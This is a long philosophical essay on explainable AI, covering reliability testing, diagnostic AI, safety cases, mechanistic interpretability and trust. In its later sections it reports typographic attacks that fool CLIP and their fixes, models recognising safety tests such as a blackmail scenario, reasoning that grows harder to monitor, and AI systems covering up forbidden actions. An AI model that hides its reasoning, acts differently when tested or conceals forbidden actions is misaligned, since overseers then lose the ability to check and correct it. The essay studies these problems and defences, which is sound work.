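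The verdict is clearly right, but it is not obvious that computational reliabilism can support it. If the network kept classifying 95% of new faces correctly, it would be reliable by Durán's definition, because its outputs would be true most of the time. Yet Durán says that belief in those outputs would be unjustified however accurate the network was. The objection then seems to be that the network's correct answers lack a good basis, and supporters of explanation make the same complaint.

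Durán's better answer is to treat scientific knowledge as evidence about reliability. *Beyond Transparency* questions in a footnote whether the network would remain as accurate on larger and more diverse datasets. Since no accepted theory connects facial features with crime, the high score probably reflects something peculiar to these photographs and would not hold for others. The example then supports computational reliabilism, because it shows how the scientific indicators can be used to detect a misleading test score.

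But people can use scientific knowledge in this way only if they know what a system responds to. They know enough about the face classifier without looking inside it, because its only input is a photograph of a face and nothing in the photograph would be a good basis for the judgment. But a chest X-ray contains both signs of disease and irrelevant marks, and people can't tell which of these a network used just from knowing that it received the image.

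The example also shows a problem with the phrase "most of the time". Suppose the police scan 10,000 people, 100 of whom are wanted, with a network that classifies 95% of each group correctly. It flags 95 of the wanted people and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the people it flags are wanted. An officer who believed the output "criminal" would usually be wrong, even though 95% of the system's outputs are true. The definition should therefore require reliability for the kind of output that someone is asked to believe.

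Durán blames transparency for Wu and Zhang's mistake, arguing that they justified the network's outputs by its own internal functions. This seems unfair, because anyone with a network's scores and the correct labels can calculate its AUC without examining its internal functions, and Durán counts accuracy as a technical indicator of reliability. Durán also acknowledges that a supporter of post hoc explanation could use such an explanation to argue that the network had ignored the scientifically relevant aspects of the pictures.

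### What testing can prove

Testing can provide strong evidence of reliability without any explanation, and simple probability theory shows how strong. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Suppose that a dose outside the safe range counts as a failure, that the true failure rate is *p*, and that the tests are independent. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

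$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If dose-AI passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Even one failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. To support a rate of 1 in a million, the hospital would need 3 million tests without a failure. If the developers retrain the system, the old tests provide little evidence about the new version unless there is some other reason to think it behaves the same way.

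Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Durán mentions Humphreys's worry about errors that are statistically insignificant but serious. If hospitals used dose-AI for 50,000 patients and it failed at this rate, about 50 patients would receive a dangerous dose.

The bound also applies only to cases like those tested. If 30 of the 3,000 test patients were children, the clean result would show only that the failure rate for children was probably below about 10%. The hospital could test more children, but only if it realised that age might matter. An explanation can make testing more efficient even where it cannot replace testing. For example, someone who understood how dose-AI used body weight might see that it was likely to fail for very small patients and test those first.

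Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. The lender can see which borrowers default, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Testing its network on thousands of past borrowers therefore wouldn't show how often it turns away good applicants. To learn that, the lender would have to approve some of the people it would normally refuse.

### Changed conditions, chosen indicators and wrong reasons

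Grote thinks that London underestimates how badly a change of conditions can affect AI systems when comparing them with drugs. Researchers often claim that a drug's effects in a trial will carry over to ordinary patients, at least if the trial included all the relevant groups. But a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff there use different cameras or label their data differently. Grote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

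This is a good reason to test a model wherever a hospital plans to use it, and to keep testing it afterwards. It is a weaker reason to demand an explanation, because nobody would have learned about the lighting in Thailand from an account of the model's inner workings. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new cases, and notes that philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials generalise.

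Another objection is that computational reliabilism does not settle which indicators a system needs. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that they never intended a fixed list, and that people can add indicators and rank them to suit the case. Grote had raised uncertainty quantification, which measures how much confidence each output warrants, in a commentary, and they accept that it could be an indicator in combination with others.

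In a later article, Grote still finds the theory too vague. Durán and Jongsma formally state that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has so far been right by luck. Grote objects that even a slight improvement on a very poor model would then count as reliable. The lender could also abuse a flexible list of indicators by choosing the ones on which its network does well. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the tests and minimum scores in advance. However, Durán's 2026 account does not resolve how to weigh conflicting indicators.

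The most difficult cases for reliabilism are systems that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Grote cites a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of deep learning models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the images or the position of patients' shoulders. If the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, they would contain the same clues, and thousands of successful tests might not reveal the problem. Images from elsewhere probably would, but only if the staff there labelled the images and positioned the patients differently. An explanation that highlighted a text marker could give reason for suspicion after a single image.

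Durán and Jongsma's response to their commentators does not deal with this directly. They say that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality, without having to become programmers. But if a model reached a correct diagnosis by relying on a text marker, its output would still look reasonable.

An explanation may not resolve such cases either. Grote points out that many diseases have no known biological markers. If a model relies on an unfamiliar pattern, doctors may be unable to tell whether the pattern is a meaningless shortcut or a sign of disease they had overlooked. Explanations are most useful for detecting shortcuts that anyone would recognise as irrelevant, like the text markers.

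### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and argues that explainability is still valuable. This argument is about whether people should use a system, not whether they are justified in believing its outputs, so it is compatible with Durán's theory of belief. It can be stated as follows:

1. What matters is how good the final decisions are.
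2. In high-stakes settings, people usually make the final decision with a system's advice.
3. The quality of decisions therefore depends on how well people use the advice and correct mistakes, as well as on how accurate it is.
4. People often do both badly when they do not understand the system.
5. Explanations can help them do better.
6. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explainable systems.

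A simple calculation supports the third premise. Suppose a system gives the right advice in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, while the loan officer would be right 70% of the time on her own. If she accepts 70% of the right advice and rejects half of the wrong advice, she makes the right decision in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68% of cases, slightly less often than she would without the system. Buijsman cites several experiments with similar results, including one in which people did no better with advice from an 86% accurate system than without it.

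Mistakes also need correcting after a decision. The refused applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think the network gave too much weight to her missed payments, but she cannot argue this unless she knows how much weight it gave them. Developers can sometimes work out what went wrong from the outputs alone, as with the moon and the traffic light, but Buijsman expects subtler errors to be harder to diagnose and fix without an explanation.

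One alternative lets people propose a different decision rule and compare its results with the system's. Buijsman objects that they would still need to know why the new rule was better. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that better results across a fair range of cases are reason enough to adopt the new rule.

The fifth premise has the weakest support. Buijsman admits that in most experiments, feature attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to people's performance. Buijsman argues that these methods did not help people understand the systems, so the experiments cannot show what real understanding would achieve. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means the argument mainly supports a kind of explanation that developers cannot yet provide. The positive evidence is a few studies, some of which used explanations designed for a particular task. Buijsman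 also suggests that people would not bother to explain important decisions to each other if doing so did not improve the decisions.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it. This leaves room for London's position, because the results of a trial comparing patients whose doctors did and did not use a system would include the effects of doctors relying on it too much or too little. Buijsman's argument therefore works well against anyone who infers from a system's accuracy that it will improve decisions, but less well against someone who has measured whether it does. Even a good trial might be too short to reveal some effects, such as errors that nobody corrects for years.

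Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems roles in which people can explain the final decision without referring to those systems. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. It examined each scan independently of the remaining radiologist, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This arrangement detected more cancers and saved a lot of work. A health insurer uses a system that automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help.

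The lender could similarly approve everyone who scores at least 0.80 and send the others to a loan officer who doesn't see their scores. A refused applicant could then discuss the decision with the person who made it. But the network would still affect people unequally, because an applicant whose postcode lowered her score from 0.82 to 0.78 would have to wait for the loan officer, while someone with the same finances in another district would be approved immediately. Buijsman also discusses arguments about what decision-makers owe the people they make decisions about, which would apply even if explanations didn't improve outcomes.

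### A system that outperforms doctors

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much people could lose by insisting on explanations. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, starts with a patient's initial complaint, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results:

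| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. On the hard cases, the difference is about 143 more correct diagnoses for every 304 patients. If a hospital could achieve anything like this in practice, refusing to use the system until someone could explain it would leave many people with the wrong diagnosis. London's warning against putting explainability before accuracy is much more persuasive when the gap is this large.

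The system's accuracy also comes mostly from its least transparent part, the language model. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents discuss each case, and people could read that discussion. But according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 got 78.9% of the hard cases right with only a short prompt, and the coordinated discussion added about four percentage points.

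These results establish reliability only for a limited range of cases. All the consultations were simulated, and UA.News notes that the comparison left out the specialists or teams who usually handle such complex cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the emergency cases came from patients admitted to hospital who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they do not represent everyone who arrives at an emergency department. When a patient's record did not contain the answer to a question, the simulation could invent one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, which suggests that some of the answers used to score such tests may be wrong. Researchers could address all of these problems with better tests, without explaining how the system works.

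Buijsman's argument raises a different problem. The study compared the system with physicians working alone, but a hospital would probably want physicians to use it. MAI-DxO was wrong in about one in six of the hard cases, and a physician who could diagnose only 36% of them herself might struggle to tell which of its diagnoses were wrong. If she accepted every diagnosis, she would be right 83% of the time on cases like these. To improve outcomes further, an explanation would have to help her reject more wrong diagnoses than right ones.

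Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who consent will use it alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. This comparison will provide better evidence of its accuracy with real patients, but finding out how patients fare when doctors act on its advice would require a further trial.

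## Safety and knowledge of a system's inner workings

Safety is the avoidance of unacceptable harm. Kästner and Crook note that no single definition of a safe AI system covers every field, but that people usually have physical and psychological harm to humans in mind. The definition says "unacceptable" because few useful machines are harmless. Someone must decide how much harm is too much, and the people who decide, such as manufacturers or regulators, are often not the people at risk. The amount of harm also depends on what happens after a system's mistakes, so a system that misdiagnoses one patient in six may do great harm or almost none.

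A system can be reliable or safe without being both. Suppose a scanner that searches airport bags for weapons is right about 999,999 bags in every million, but the one it gets wrong contains a bomb. The scanner is extremely reliable, but the airport may still be right to call it unsafe. A film service whose suggestions people dislike six times out of ten is unreliable but safe, because its bad suggestions don't hurt anyone.

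Developers sometimes have to give up accuracy for safety. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of a self-driving car whose developers accept many false alarms so that it misses fewer pedestrians. Suppose the car judges 10,000 shapes, of which 100 are people. At one setting it misses two people and brakes needlessly for 50 other shapes, for 52 mistakes in total. At a more cautious setting it misses nobody but brakes needlessly 500 times. The cautious car is right 95% of the time instead of 99.5%, but it is almost certainly safer, unless its sudden braking causes collisions behind it.

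Correct outputs can also do harm, as when a chatbot gives someone accurate instructions for making a poison. Safety depends on a system's surroundings too. The same scanner is safer in an airport where staff also search bags by hand, and nobody could learn that from the scanner's network.

### Kästner and Crook's argument

Kästner and Crook hold that safety nevertheless depends on knowing how a system works inside, at least where the stakes are high. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

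1. To use an AI system safely in a high-stakes setting, people must be able to anticipate how it will behave in new situations.
2. Testing cannot cover all of those situations.
3. Explanations tailored to single contexts do not add up to a picture of how the whole system works, and anticipation requires such a picture.
4. Mechanistic interpretability can supply one.
5. So safe use in high-stakes settings requires mechanistic interpretability as well as testing.

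Testing every possible input is impractical even for tiny images. A black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and checking a billion of them every second would take some 40 trillion years. Testers therefore use samples, but smugglers may pack bags in ways the samples don't cover. Developers of language models face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and describes the company's tests as proxies.

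Kästner and Crook do not deny that LIME and counterfactuals work well for the purposes they suit, but they object that each method captures only one kind of information and that the results remain unconnected. They compare this with brain research, where EEG measures electrical potentials but reveals nothing about the brain's structure. An attribution might show which part of one X-ray led the scanner to raise the alarm, but not what the scanner would do with a type of bag it had never scanned.

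As evidence that mechanistic interpretability can do better, they cite work by Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. To learn how the network detects curves, Olah's team generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and used these to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families, such as detectors of lines or of colour contrasts. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input, and found that simple edge filters combine into short lines, which combine into curves. This circuit contains about 50,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, yet its method can be described in a few sentences.

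The researchers also tried to disprove their explanation. To check whether the neurons recognised only particular curved objects, they showed the network artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a false account of the circuit would very probably have failed it.

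This is excellent evidence that people can sometimes recover a learned mechanism exactly enough to rebuild it. But the mechanism only recognises curves, which is a much simpler task than recognising a gun, and an account of some early layers does not yet explain the whole network.

Requiring people to anticipate a system's behaviour also seems too strict. A lift with a good emergency brake can be safe even if nobody can predict when its cable will snap. An airport can tolerate some unexpected behaviour from its scanner if it has other ways to stop a weapon that the scanner misses. The argument is most convincing where a single failure would be disastrous and there is no other safeguard.

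### The apple and the paper label

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. It can be used to classify a picture by choosing which of several captions fits best. Researchers found that when they stuck a written label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as the object named on the label. Kästner and Crook write that the label read "phone", but the handwritten note in the photograph published by The Decoder reads "iPod". Similarly, CLIP classified a picture of a dog as pizza when the word "pizza" was added to it.

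According to Kästner and Crook, developers could not have foreseen this error through ordinary reliability testing. Few photographs in a standard test set show a fruit with the wrong name attached. An attribution for the misread picture would have highlighted the paper, so a developer could have seen where the problem was, but not why CLIP relied on the word rather than the fruit.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written text about it. If the word "pizza" activates much the same neurons as a picture of a pizza, this explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict others. For instance, The Decoder describes a neuron for finance that several dollar signs activate. The model classified a picture of a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were scattered over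 it.

Analysis of the neurons therefore linked an odd mistake to a general weakness with a known cause. Progress was also possible without any knowledge of neurons. A tester with a pen and some sticky notes could have discovered the problem, and users later found that better-worded captions made it much less common. The analysis provided a reason to look for such failures and some idea of how far they would extend.

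It later also helped researchers to change the model. The researchers behind *Dyslexify* (2025) trained two simple classifiers on the activity in each layer of CLIP, one to predict the object in the picture and the other to predict the word written on it. They traced the written word to certain attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the image to another. They then switched those heads off:

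$$\mathcal{H}_{i,\ell,\text{cls}}(z) \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for all } \mathcal{H}_{i,\ell} \in \mathcal{C}$$

Here *H<sub>i,ℓ</sub>* is head *i* in layer *ℓ*, *z* is the activity that reaches it, and *C* is the set of heads that carry text. The label "cls" marks the position where CLIP gathers its summary of the whole image. The heads in *C* no longer add anything to that summary, so text in the image has less influence on the classification.

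*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a similar defence and its limits. The chosen heads respond to scrambled letters much as they do to real words, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.79, so an attacker gains little by changing the word or the font. But the evaluation did not cover handwriting, like the note on the original apple, or strongly warped or very faint letters. Switching off these heads also makes CLIP worse at reading text that people want it to read, such as street signs, so even a repair based on a good explanation needs its own tests.

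### Can anyone explain a large model this way?

Kästner and Crook consider six objections, most of them about whether the method can succeed at all. The obvious one is that models are too large. GPT-3, already an old model when they wrote, has 175 billion parameters, too many to study one by one. They reply that researchers look for patterns, each of which may involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, and that software can do part of the searching. They add that an explanation can be useful without describing individual parameters.

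Another worry is that networks may work in ways for which people have no concepts. Scientists have often dealt with this problem by inventing new concepts, and Olah's team borrowed the idea of a recurring "motif" from systems biology. A related objection is that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions. Kästner and Crook answer that the parts need not be neurons or layers, since a function may be spread over many of them, and that only research can settle how far a given network divides.

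Critics also point out that biologists still do not understand the brain, which makes biology a discouraging model to follow. Kästner and Crook answer this well by pointing to advantages that AI researchers have over neuroscientists. AI researchers know every connection in an artificial network, can run any experiment on it as often as they like, and can design new networks to be easier to study.

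The remaining objections concern whether the effort is worthwhile. One is that companies may release new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook expect that some findings will carry over from one model to the next. They also suggest that a requirement that is slow to meet might be a benefit, because it would give democracies time to respond before companies deploy a technology that is hard to withdraw. However, this argument supports delay more than explanation, since a long trial would provide the same time. They concede that understanding a network's insides will not let people predict all its effects on society, but think this knowledge will generalise better than explanations of single cases.

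Their reply about size creates a problem for their own argument. They want an account of the whole system because a partial one might miss the behaviour that matters in a new situation. But an abstract account also leaves out detail, and the dangerous behaviour may be in that detail.

### The case against

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, centres on that difficulty. They wrote it soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability. Amodei hoped that researchers could understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful, and spoke of an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

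Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole behaves in ways that no part does. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People cannot fully explain even their own choices. A driver may be unable to say why she took one parking space and not the next, because too many small influences affected her decision.

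Their most serious argument is that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation will tend to omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones.

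They also cite a poor record:

- Images generated to show what activates a neuron are often too strange to interpret, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset, where the pattern vanished.
- Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
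- Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a model's activity as a small number of active "features", did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour a top-down approach called representation engineering. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. A model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that its overall organisation matters more than any single component.

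Defenders have answered the charge about complex systems fairly well. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and an account of the organ is still mechanistic if it leaves out the molecules. They conclude that the field can dismiss the charge of "reductionism", and that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them predict and change the network's behaviour. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, and on that definition some of the dispute is about what the term means.

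The argument from compression is harder to answer. The curve circuit shows that 50,000 parameters can have a short description, but a circuit that detects curves is probably among the simplest in its network. A better reply is that safety questions are often narrower than "how does this model work?". For example, the question of whether written text affects a scanner's verdict has a short answer, however large the scanner's network is. This reply defends using knowledge of a system's inner workings to answer particular questions, but not the picture of the whole system that Kästner and Crook wanted, because nobody can list in advance all the questions worth asking.

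### What researchers have found inside large models

Research has since made more progress than Hendrycks and Hiscott's list suggests, though it remains well short of a full explanation. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how Anthropic's researchers traced ten kinds of behaviour in its language model Claude. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", the concept "rabbit" became active before the model began the line. When the researchers removed "rabbit" or put in "green", the line changed accordingly. The same internal features also became active when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

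The rhyme experiment is good evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change. A safety engineer would want to know whether the model plans in a similar way during riskier tasks.

Attempts to map everything inside a model fared worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts their history. In 2023, researchers found that combinations of neurons, rather than single neurons, seemed to stand for concepts, and they identified a combination for "God" in a toy model with 512 neurons. By 2025 the method was running into problems on real language models. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A combination that supposedly stood for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no evident connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical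 work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make AI safer, with experiments to measure progress. One reader objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their work. This is a fair defence of basic science, but it gives regulators no reason to count on results by a particular date.

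Examining a model's inner workings can help show whether its safety tests are reliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports how Anthropic examined this in its model Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It declined on ethical grounds to use this for blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. A translation of its internal activity did, and included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of the 16 evaluations that Anthropic checked for such signs, the translations indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, the model almost never said so.

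The translations come from two networks that Anthropic trains together. One turns the model's internal activity into English, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the English alone. The text has to contain enough information for the reconstruction to succeed, which ties it more closely to the model than the reasons a model ordinarily gives. But the training rewards a good reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so a fluent sentence could preserve the right information and still mislead a human reader.

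Knowing that a model suspects it is being tested is not enough to predict how its behaviour will differ elsewhere. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test still had some value.

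In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire revived hopes of a fuller explanation by estimating that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. If so, researchers may have given up on single neurons too soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, collects reactions to the work, which some called a historic breakthrough and some specialists thought was merely fine. He concludes that it is an important advance but does not mean anyone will soon solve interpretability. Knowing what most parts do also does not explain how they work together. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes an older warning from Chris Olah, who led the work on curves, that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

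Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to understand fully how networks work, by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

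Understanding a model's inner workings has become more urgent because easier ways of monitoring it, such as reading its written reasoning, are becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

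Researchers have had more success translating internal activity into text than finding a complete account of a system's inner workings, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

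These results support a weaker version of Kästner and Crook's argument. Knowledge of a model's inner workings can reveal dangers that tests miss, and sometimes shows developers what to change. But nobody has a complete account of how a large model works inside, and two leading teams have stopped making such an account their main aim. If safe use required one, no high-stakes use of a large model would be safe today. To show that a particular use is safe, a developer has to combine partial explanations with other evidence.

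### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that overall claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which claim is weak. McDermid and colleagues, who call it an assurance case, say it matters more for newer and more complicated systems.

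McDermid and colleagues think explanations could support a safety case both before and after deployment. Before deployment, explanations could help developers justify their choice of model and training data to a regulator. Afterwards, explanations of individual outputs could show whether the original assumptions still hold, so that the developers can revise the case. They add that an explanation method can describe how a system reached an output, but the developers must say why the design was reasonable.

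A simplified safety case for the airport scanner shows how much of the work an explanation can do:

| Claim | Main support | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 weapons in ordinary cabin bags | Tests on bags like this airport's | Ideas about which bags to test |
| Writing inside a bag does not change the result | An account of how the network handles text, confirmed by tests | Much of the evidence |
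| No other trick changes the result | No available method can establish this | Disproof, if someone finds a trick |
| A weapon that the scanner misses is unlikely to reach an aircraft | A second scanner and hand searches | Evidence that the two scanners do not share a weakness |
| Staff use the scanner only for cabin bags | Rules and training | Nothing |

Mechanistic work is best suited to claims like the one about writing, which concerns one possible cause of failure. Researchers can look for the components that carry information about text and switch them off. They would then test the scanner with many kinds of labels, including letters cut from metal foil, which show up on an X-ray.

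The claim that no other trick would work is different because it covers every trick the developers have not thought of. If they search inside the network, they might find one that refutes the claim. If they find nothing, there may still be a trick somewhere they did not look. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind making this point about AI systems that secretly pursue the wrong goals. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate such misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A safety case should therefore not rest on an explanation just because it reveals no problem. The airport needs protection that works even if the scanner has a weakness nobody knows about, so the next claim in the table relies on other barriers.

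Knowing how the scanners work internally can help engineers see whether those barriers might fail together. Suppose the first scanner misses 1 weapon in 1,000 and the second misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 in 100,000. But if written labels cause half of the first scanner's misses, and the same labels always make the second scanner miss too, both will miss about 1 weapon in 2,000, fifty times as many as with independent mistakes. Testing each scanner on its own would not reveal this. Engineers who knew that text affected the results of both networks would have a reason to test the scanners together, or to replace one with a scanner of a different design.

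No explanation can settle how many missed weapons are acceptable or whether staff will follow the rules. If the airport cannot support one of the claims, it can also limit how it uses the scanner. It might let the scanner trigger extra searches but never clear a bag on its own. A missed weapon would then leave passengers no worse off than before, as long as staff do not search less carefully because the scanner is there.

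Developers of advanced language models now make comparable arguments, but these do not yet rest mainly on knowledge of the models' inner workings. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR questioned the method but agreed with the conclusion, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Tests of what a model can do may support a claim of low risk for now, but that support weakens as models become more capable. Developers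 will then need better evidence about a model's aims or stricter limits on what it can access.

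## Trust and trustworthiness

A safety case may convince a regulator that an airport can use its scanner, but the staff who act on the scanner's results still have to decide how far to trust it. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that warrants that trust. Reliance is acting as if the system will work, which people can do without trusting it. For example, a loan officer whose employer forbids her to overrule the network relies on its scores even if she does not trust them.

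People also trust what does not deserve it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her because they did not know this.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". The difference shows when something goes wrong. If a friend reveals a secret, it makes sense to feel betrayed and expect an apology. If a car does not start, its owner may be disappointed, but she would be wrong to expect it to apologize. Giubilini, writing on Oxford University's practical ethics blog, borrows Richard Holton's case of a climber who can grab either a rope or a companion's hand. Even if the two are equally reliable, she could resent only the companion for letting her down.

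Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites Annette Baier, for whom trust is reliance on another person's good will, and Russell Hardin, who thinks it requires believing that the other person's interests include one's own. AI systems meet neither condition, because they have no good will towards anyone and no motive to act in a patient's interests. On these accounts, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

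Durán and Pozzi describe several ways to avoid this conclusion. Some philosophers argue that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, and that this is enough for trust. Nickel thinks that people trust a system when they give it discretion to decide, and that its designers must meet the resulting expectations. Sutrop holds that people never really trust the system, only its designers and developers.

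Sutrop's view explains much of what people say. An applicant who says she does not trust the lender's network may mean that she suspects the lender. If the lender knew that postcodes lowered some scores unfairly and kept quiet, she could reasonably feel that the lender had betrayed her. But trust in the developers is not enough, since honest and well-meaning developers can still build a bad network. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) plausibly locate trustworthiness in a network of people and technology rather than in the technology alone. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly wants to make the whole social and technical setting of AI worthy of trust.

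The source of the doubt matters more than the choice of word. If the applicant's real worry is that the lender is cheating her, attributions for the 0.74 do little to address it, because they contain no information about the lender's motives. From here on, "trust" has its wider sense, in which people can trust a system to varying degrees.

### The explainability-trust hypothesis

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) examine what they call the explainability-trust hypothesis, which they find throughout the XAI literature. The hypothesis is that explainability is a suitable means of producing trust in a stakeholder. People who see that a system decides for sensible reasons have a reason to trust it, but several experiments found that explanations had no effect on trust, and a few found that they reduced it. Kästner and colleagues give three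 reasons why this might happen.

Explaining a system may not increase a person's trust in it, for three reasons. First, the person may already trust the system completely, and studies show that some people start with very high trust in automated systems. Second, the explanation may reveal a fault. A loan officer who learns that the system lowers scores in certain districts will probably trust it less. Third, the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system, so it gives her no reason to change her mind.

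Only the third case is clearly a failure of the explanation. In the second, the explanation worked, although a company that wanted more customers would be unhappy with the result. Kästner and colleagues distinguish this commercial motive from society's interest in reliable technology being trusted as it deserves. A company with the commercial motive wants trust whether or not its product is good, and explanations will not always help it gain that trust.

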